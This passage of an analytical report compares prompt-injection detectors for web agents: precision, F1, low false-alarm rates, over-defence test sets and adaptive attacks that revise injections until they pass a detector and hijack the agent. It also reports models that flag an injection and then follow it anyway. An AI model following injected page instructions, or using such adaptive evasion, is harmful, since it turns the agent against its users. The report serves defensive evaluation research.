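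Precision alone isn't enough to choose a model, because a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm. In this example, GPT-6 Astra catches about 17 more attacks than Claude Opus 5.5 but raises about 10,300 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed attack is at least 600 times as harmful as a false alarm (own arithmetic). That could be true for an agent with access to a bank account, but it seems unlikely for one that summarises news articles.

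Chen and colleagues don't report how many pages the deployed agent read, so their data can't be used to check whether one page in 1,000 is a realistic share for injections. They report that the agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages over a little more than a year. Of all the pages they collected, 58,036 passed the vote as real injections. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been correct (own arithmetic).

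A classifier with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 10% if about 1.3 pages in 1,000 contained an attack. The TPR and FPR are guesses, and an FPR of 0.1% would imply that attacks were ten times rarer. The models that voted on the pages may also have rejected some real attacks. Still, the 10% figure suggests that one in 1,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for this browser, and that a precision near 98% on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision in use.

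### F1 is not a detection rate

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 21% of attacks (its recall) and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of clean pages. Its precision was 0.98 and its F1 was about 0.35. Readers often mistake F1 for the share of attacks caught, and some press reports presented this score as a detection rate of 35%.

A detector that catches nearly all attacks can also have a low F1 if it raises many false alarms. On the HTML pages of *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 98% of the attacks (own arithmetic), but its F1 was 74 out of 100 because it also flagged two thirds of the clean pages.

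Prompt Guard 2 has a much lower F1 score than GPT-5. But if one page in 1,000 were attacked, about 4% of Prompt Guard 2's alarms would be correct, compared with about 1.3% for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort (own arithmetic). Prompt Guard 2 is still a weak detector because it misses so many attacks. A fair comparison would measure how many attacks GPT-5 catches when it flags only 0.4% of clean pages, as Prompt Guard 2 does, but we can't work that out from GPT-5's yes-or-no answers.

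### What to do with refusals

The way researchers count refusals can change a model's rank. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 42% of the attacked HTML pages in *BrowseSafe++* and 18% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues score the model in two ways, shown in the first two rows of the table below. The last row and all the detection rates are this report's own calculations.

| Treatment of refused pages | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged | F1 |
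|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 6.5% | 90.4 |
| Counted as flagged | 94% | 23.6% | 86.6 |
| Counted as passed | 52% | 5.3% | 66 |

Claude Fable 5.1 ranks third on HTML, behind BrowseSafe-Guard and GPT-6 Astra, when refused pages are excluded. Counting refusals as flags drops it to eighth. Its FPR more than triples because most of its false alarms are then clean pages that it refused to judge.

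If the agent stops when the model refuses to give a verdict, users lose access to nearly a quarter of clean pages, but if it continues, almost half of the attacks get through. Excluding the refusals shows how well the model classifies the pages it answers, but not how either system would perform. It also means that the model is scored on a different set of pages from the other detectors, with fewer attacked pages.

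Chen and colleagues also left out Claude Opus 5.5's refusals, but this matters much less because the model answered about 95% of pages. By our calculation, counting the refusals as flags would raise its FPR on HTML from 4% to about 5%.

### From one segment to a whole task

Liu and colleagues assumed independent errors when they estimated that the text ensemble would wrongly flag 15.5% of pages, but they could have counted the wrongly flagged pages instead. The ensemble's false-alarm rate of 2.5% per comment or issue amounts to 20 false alarms. These lie on at most 20 of the 120 pages, so the page rate can't exceed 16.7% (own arithmetic), and it is lower if any of them share a page.

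With 6.7 segments per page and independent errors, a segment detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% per segment to keep false alarms to 1% of pages. At PromptArmor's rate of 0.25% on these comments and issues, about 1.7% of pages would trigger a false alarm (own arithmetic).

Users will care more about false alarms per task than per page. Suppose an agent reads 30 clean pages to compare hotels. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% for BrowseSafe-Guard at its usual threshold on HTML, 71% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra (own arithmetic). In practice, a detector will tend to make errors on the same kinds of site, so some tasks will have several false alarms and others none. GPT-6 Astra would still average more than four false alarms per task, because the average doesn't depend on whether errors are independent.

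This gives a practical way to choose the rate for a comparison. If each alarm stops the agent and the user will accept one interruption in about 30 such tasks, the FPR per page should be around 0.1%. If an alarm only sends the page to a slower and more careful model, 1% or even 5% may be fine. If it isn't clear how people will use a detector, a paper should report its TPR at several rates, measured on whole pages.

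### Testing at very low rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compare general text detectors at low false positive rates. They argue that a company screening all the requests to its language model will see mostly harmless chat, so a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of it isn't usable. Their main results give true positive rates at four false positive rates between 1% and 0.05%. They re-tuned the rival detectors' thresholds so that all the detectors were compared at the same false positive rates.

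Results for the original Prompt Guard, Meta's predecessor to Prompt Guard 2, show why the choice of false-positive rate (FPR) matters. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Cutting the FPR to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught 12.8%. Meta had reported that it caught 71% at the same FPR on Meta's own data.

The table shows some of the results. AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, so it also counts performance at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. InjecGuard is another small classifier, and the last two rows show versions of the detector that Jacob and colleagues trained.

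| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184M parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, 8B parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard has the higher AUROC, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Prompt Guard is ahead again at 0.1% and behind again at 0.05%, so Jacob and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false positive rates. Because the two curves cross, neither detector is better overall, and the better choice depends on the false positive rate the user needs. The smaller PromptShield model catches no attacks at 0.05% because its only threshold with so few false alarms flags nothing.

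The large PromptShield model leads in every column, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its advantage over the older detectors. But unlike them, it was trained on a separate part of the same benchmark. Jacob and colleagues also set all the thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake, and they recommend using separate validation data. The mistake applies to every detector, but it makes the published rates look more exact than they would be for someone who had to choose a threshold in advance.

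Measuring very low FPRs takes a lot of clean data. The PromptShield test has about 24,000 samples, so an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to at most 12 wrongly flagged texts, and a few unusual texts can shift all the results reported at that rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's FPR is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 independent clean pages without a single false alarm (own arithmetic). The WebSentinel test has 1,252 clean pages, too few to show this. *BrowseSafe++* has 9,175 clean test pages, enough to compare detectors at 0.1%.

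A table of TPRs at fixed FPRs can mislead if its labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues head the columns of their table 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%, but their text gives the rates as 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The text must be right, because the TPRs rise from left to right, and a detector can't catch more attacks when it's allowed fewer false alarms. The embedding classifier's 12% in the last column is therefore its TPR at an FPR of 5%, and readers who trusted the 0.01% heading would think the detector was far more precise than it is.

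### Which clean text?

An FPR also depends on the clean data used to measure it. A detector may pass thousands of ordinary sentences and still flag a harmless question about how to ignore a warning in code. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set called NotInject to measure this problem, which the paper calls over-defence. The set contains 339 harmless texts with words that are common in injections.

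The researchers found candidate words by ranking every word by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless text, then looking for words whose ranks differed greatly. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked that all of them were harmless.

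*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a preprint of an earlier version of this work, reports that the original Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 43%, while GPT-4o and InjecGuard, the detector that became PIGuard, each flagged 13%. NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that flags nothing would score 100%, and Li and Liu's description of about 60% correct as close to random guessing doesn't mean much. Llama Guard 3 classified 99.7% of the sentences correctly but caught only 28% of the malicious texts in their other tests.

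A false-alarm rate on NotInject should therefore be reported with a detection rate measured at the same threshold. Newer guard models raise far fewer false alarms on the set. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for LLaDA-Guard, the guard model it proposes. In the same paper, IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.5% of the latter. NotInject has been public since 2024, so some of this progress may come from training on similar sentences. Its texts are also short, and a version for web agents would need whole pages, such as a news article that quotes an injection.

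The original Prompt Guard's false positive rate varies too much between datasets for a single number to describe it: 2.9% on the data of Jacob and colleagues, 73% on the ordinary harmless text of Li and Liu, and 99% on NotInject. Part of the gap may arise because Jacob and colleagues counted only the detector's injection label and ignored its separate label for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

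This limits what a developer can learn by tuning a new detector to a competitor's published FPR. A vendor did this in its paper on Gate AI, choosing a separate threshold to match each competitor's FPR. This method is better than comparing default settings because the new detector can't win just by flagging more. But if the competitor had an FPR of 1% on difficult webpages and the new detector has 1% on ordinary emails, their thresholds aren't equally strict. The attacks may also differ, so the detection rates still come from different tests. It would be better to run both detectors on the same pages. If the competitor's detector isn't available but its test data are, the new detector should at least be tested on those data.

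## Does a higher detection score mean better protection?

A missed injection harms the user only if the agent obeys it, so the detector with the better score isn't always the safer one. Suppose that detector A catches 90 of 100 attacks and the agent would obey all ten of the others. Detector B catches only 80, but the agent would obey just five of the other twenty. Detector A has the better score, yet twice as many attacks succeed with it. (These numbers are invented.)

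More generally, let the attack success rate (ASR) be the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. If the agent never sees a page that the detector flags, then

$$\text{ASR}=(1-\text{TPR})\cdot s_{\text{missed}}+\text{TPR}\cdot s_{\text{blocked}},$$

where $s_{\text{missed}}$ is the success rate of attacks on pages that the detector passes, and $s_{\text{blocked}}$ is the success rate on pages that it blocks. The second rate is usually close to zero, though an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's task may be happy to have the page blocked.

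Tests on a fixed list of injections measure only the true positive rate, and only for injections that nobody revised in response to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, typically more than 90% of the time.

### Do rankings on fixed injections hold?

Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks from *BrowseSafe++*, using an automated attacker called BrowseSafe-Adapt. The attacker first tries the original injection. If that fails, one language model reviews what the agent did and another revises the injection, for up to 64 attempts. A verifier with a fixed definition of success checks the agent's answer and any changes the agent made in the test environment.

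| Model running the agent | Original injection succeeds | Succeeds within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The ranking changes a lot once the attacker can adapt. Kimi K2 obeyed only six of the original injections (own arithmetic), which made it one of the safest agents in the table, but it was the easiest to hijack with adaptive attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 went from fourth place to first.

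Retrying could explain part of the increase, but not most of it. The attacker had one attempt with the original injection and up to 64 in total. If each attempt against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an independent 4% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed on 28% of tasks (own arithmetic). With adaptation, eight attempts succeeded on 79%.

A stronger objection is that BrowseSafe-Adapt has access to the agent's whole run, while someone who posts a comment on a forum normally doesn't. But an attacker could practise on their own copy of an agent. *BrowseSafe++* offers some support for this concern, because its attacker succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks, though it attacked each model separately.

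These results are for agents without a detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences, including the detector PIGuard. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. PIGuard was among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on these defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them, so that choice may explain some of the increase.

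A defence's score also depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum budget. So a defence that resists 87% of attacks in one paper may be no better than one that resists 66% in another, if the second paper gave the attacker a larger budget.

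### Adaptive tests of webpage detectors

Wang and colleagues tested WebSentinel against AgentVigil, an automated attack that two of them had helped develop. They ran the attack only on VPI pages, with at most 20 optimisation steps and GPT-4o as the agent's model. The agent read one page and chose one action, and a language model judged whether that action served the attacker. WebSentinel's miss rate rose from 0.007 to 0.020, but the detector still reduced AgentVigil's success rate from 0.64 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues say that injections had to become less harmful to pass WebSentinel's checks.

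This is good evidence that WebSentinel withstands a modest attack, but it doesn't show that WebSentinel withstands attacks better than PromptArmor or any other baseline, because none of the baselines were tested against AgentVigil. PromptArmor might also have cut the success rate to 0.06.

The sample was probably small as well. The three rates measured under attack (0.020, 0.64 and 0.06) don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 144 pages in the VPI set, but they do fit 50 or 100 pages. A miss rate of 0.020 would then mean one or two missed pages, and the 95% interval for one miss in 50 is about 0.1% to 11% (own arithmetic). Oddly, the attack also succeeded three times as often as WebSentinel missed it. If the agent never acted on a flagged page, the success rate couldn't exceed the miss rate, so the two figures may come from different pages or different stages of the attack.

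Liu and colleagues tested PromptArmor on WASP injections that they had rewritten by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim. Its detection rate fell from 0.70 to 0.36. Their main results give 0.61 rather than 0.70 for the original injections, so PromptArmor detected either 29 or 21 fewer of the 84 segments (own arithmetic), a large drop either way. But they didn't test the rewritten injections on an agent, so some of those that PromptArmor now missed may no longer have worked. They call this an adaptive attack but also state that they didn't test attacks optimised against the detectors.

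BrowseSafe's best-known outside test comes from Lasso Security, a company that sells competing protection. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) report that 36% of their malicious inputs, which used standard techniques, passed the detector. BrowseSafe missed about 16% on its own benchmark. They don't state in the text how many inputs they tried. With 50 independent inputs, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 49%, and with 1,000, from 33% to 39% (own arithmetic). Lasso's software generated many variations of each base prompt, so the inputs weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

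Dror and colleagues deliberately tested BrowseSafe without connecting it to an agent and counted every input it let through as a successful hack, so their 36% is a miss rate, not an attack success rate. They give no false-alarm rate and no results for other detectors on the same inputs. Oxenberg argues in TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) that fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly because attackers adapt to them once they are public. That is a fair point, but the 36% doesn't show whether BrowseSafe is more vulnerable to adaptive attackers than other detectors.

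*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing defences on equal terms. Its test, AdaptiveVPI, uses 360 pages with malicious pop-ups, half for agents that work only from screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of page elements. The attacker knows how each defence works but not its weights, and has up to ten rounds per page against each one. It can't use what it learns from one defence against the next.

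AdaptiveVPI records whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action. When a detector raises an alarm, the attack counts as successful only if the harmful action came first. AdaptiveVPI determines the result from page addresses, the agent's actions and the site's logs, so no language model has to judge it. On average, the agent completed the harmful action in 91.9% of attacks against ten defence set-ups for screenshot agents, and in 92.0% against eleven for the other agents.

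The list of defences includes SnapGuard, but the only ones from *WAInjectBench* are the two embedding classifiers and the prompted LLaVA model. These three were weak even on fixed attacks, and LLaVA had never flagged anything. The high average is therefore little evidence about PromptArmor or WebSentinel.

### A detector in front of an agent

Chen and colleagues also repeated their adaptive test with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each Markdown page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read it. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and continued with the task. The last column is this report's own calculation.

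| | Without detector | With detector | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% | −66% |
| Succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% | −24% |
| Succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% | −10% |
| Clean tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% | −7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but successful attacks fell by only two thirds, from 41 to 14. If the injections it missed had been no more effective than the rest, and blocking had always stopped the attack, only about two would have succeeded (own arithmetic). So either the missed injections were unusually effective, or some attacks worked even though the agent never saw the page. The latter did happen over the full search, where 14 attacks reached their goal on blocked pages, including some meant to disrupt the task.

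The detector's benefit shrinks as the attacker gets more attempts. Within 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 83% of the tasks, finding an injection that passed the detector and worked on the agent. The detector did raise the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17. It helped more when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a different answer. The attacker's success rate on goals that required such a change fell from 82% to 67%.

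BrowseSafe-Guard also flagged about 71 of the 1,024 clean pages, and the agent completed 68 fewer tasks on them, so nearly every false alarm made a task fail (own arithmetic). If an agent carried out 100,000 tasks and met an attack in one of every 1,000, the detector would cause about 6,600 extra task failures. It would prevent about three successful attacks if the attackers used existing injections, or about 19 if each attacker had eight attempts (own arithmetic).

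That seems like a poor trade-off for an agent that mostly summarises articles. The stricter threshold flags fewer than 1% of clean Markdown pages and would probably recover most of the lost tasks, but Chen and colleagues don't report results for an agent using it.

Completing the user's task doesn't show that the agent was safe, either. With the detector on, 194 successful attacks changed something, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task. In those cases, the user would have received the right answer and had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

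The experiment tested only one detector with one agent. It shows that BrowseSafe-Guard gives some protection, but not that it gives more than GPT-6 Astra or Prompt Guard 2 would in its place.

### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same attacked pages twice, once with a request to classify the page and once with an ordinary user task. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the classification test.

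The fifteen models flagged about 78% of all attacked Markdown pages on average (own arithmetic from the published rates). They flagged the injections that they followed only slightly less often, at 74%. The comparison is rough because models that followed many injections count for more in the 74%, but it suggests that recognising an injection when asked has little to do with resisting it during a task.

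Models with similar detection rates can differ in how often they follow the injections they flag. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each flagged about 97% or 98% of the attacked pages, but GPT-5.5 flagged and then followed an injection on 2% of pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 20%.

The outcome measure also matters here. Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse than GPT-5.5 in the classification experiment, where the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone or format that only the injection had requested. In the adaptive test, which required the attacker to reach the whole goal, Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to hijack and did much better than GPT-5.5.

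Detection is still useful because a separate detector can withhold a page before the agent's model can follow the injection in it. If each model had first screened its own pages, it would have blocked about three quarters of the injections it later followed, but also many clean pages. However, a model's detection score is a poor reason to trust it as an agent when no detector screens its pages.

### Cost and delay

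A detector protects only the pages it checks, and operators are more likely to check every page if doing so is cheap and fast. BrowseSafe-Guard costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models cost $19 to $181. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure is the cost of renting a graphics card and the others are list prices, but the difference is at least a hundredfold, too large for small corrections to eliminate.

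Checking 30 pages during a task would cost about half a cent with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $0.57 and $5.42 with a frontier model (own arithmetic). The trained detector takes 0.21 seconds per HTML page and 0.08 seconds per Markdown page, so it would add about six seconds to the task if the pages were HTML. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly took 23 seconds or more per page on the first BrowseSafe benchmark, so it would add over eleven minutes if it checked the pages one after another.

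A detector that is cheap to run could also catch more attacks by checking the HTML, Markdown and accessibility tree of every page. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single text view, but 88% when an alarm on any of the three was enough. Checking all three would also raise more false alarms.

Most comparisons leave out delay and computing cost. Liu and colleagues measured neither. Wang and colleagues don't report WebSentinel's running time in seconds or its price, so readers can't tell whether its higher accuracy is worth the extra calls to GPT-4o.

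### What equal treatment requires

Researchers should test every detector with the same starting injections, number of attempts, model for revising the attacks and feedback to the attacker. They should also adapt the attacks to each detector separately. Attacks optimised against one detector and replayed against another are easier for the second to detect, which gives it an advantage whether it is a baseline or the new detector.

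It is hard to give an attacker equal knowledge of BrowseSafe and a commercial model. Anyone can download BrowseSafe and study it, but an attacker can only query the commercial model. Limiting the attacker to queries in the experiment treats both detectors alike, but it probably understates the risk to BrowseSafe, whose weights are public. A second test that gives the attacker full access to BrowseSafe would measure how much the risk increases.

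Researchers should test each detector in an agent, keeping the model, tools and response to an alarm the same, and include a run with no detector. They should also set each detector's threshold beforehand so that the agent completes about the same share of clean tasks. Otherwise a detector could stop more attacks simply by blocking many harmless pages. Attack success rates after several different numbers of attempts would be more useful than a single rate, because BrowseSafe-Guard's relative benefit was more than twice as large after eight attempts as after 64.

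At an average of 17 attempts per task, such a test on 1,024 tasks takes about 17,000 agent runs for each detector (own arithmetic). A sample of 200 tasks would need about 3,400 runs per detector, which is more manageable when comparing three or four detectors and still much more informative than a single attack on the new detector alone.
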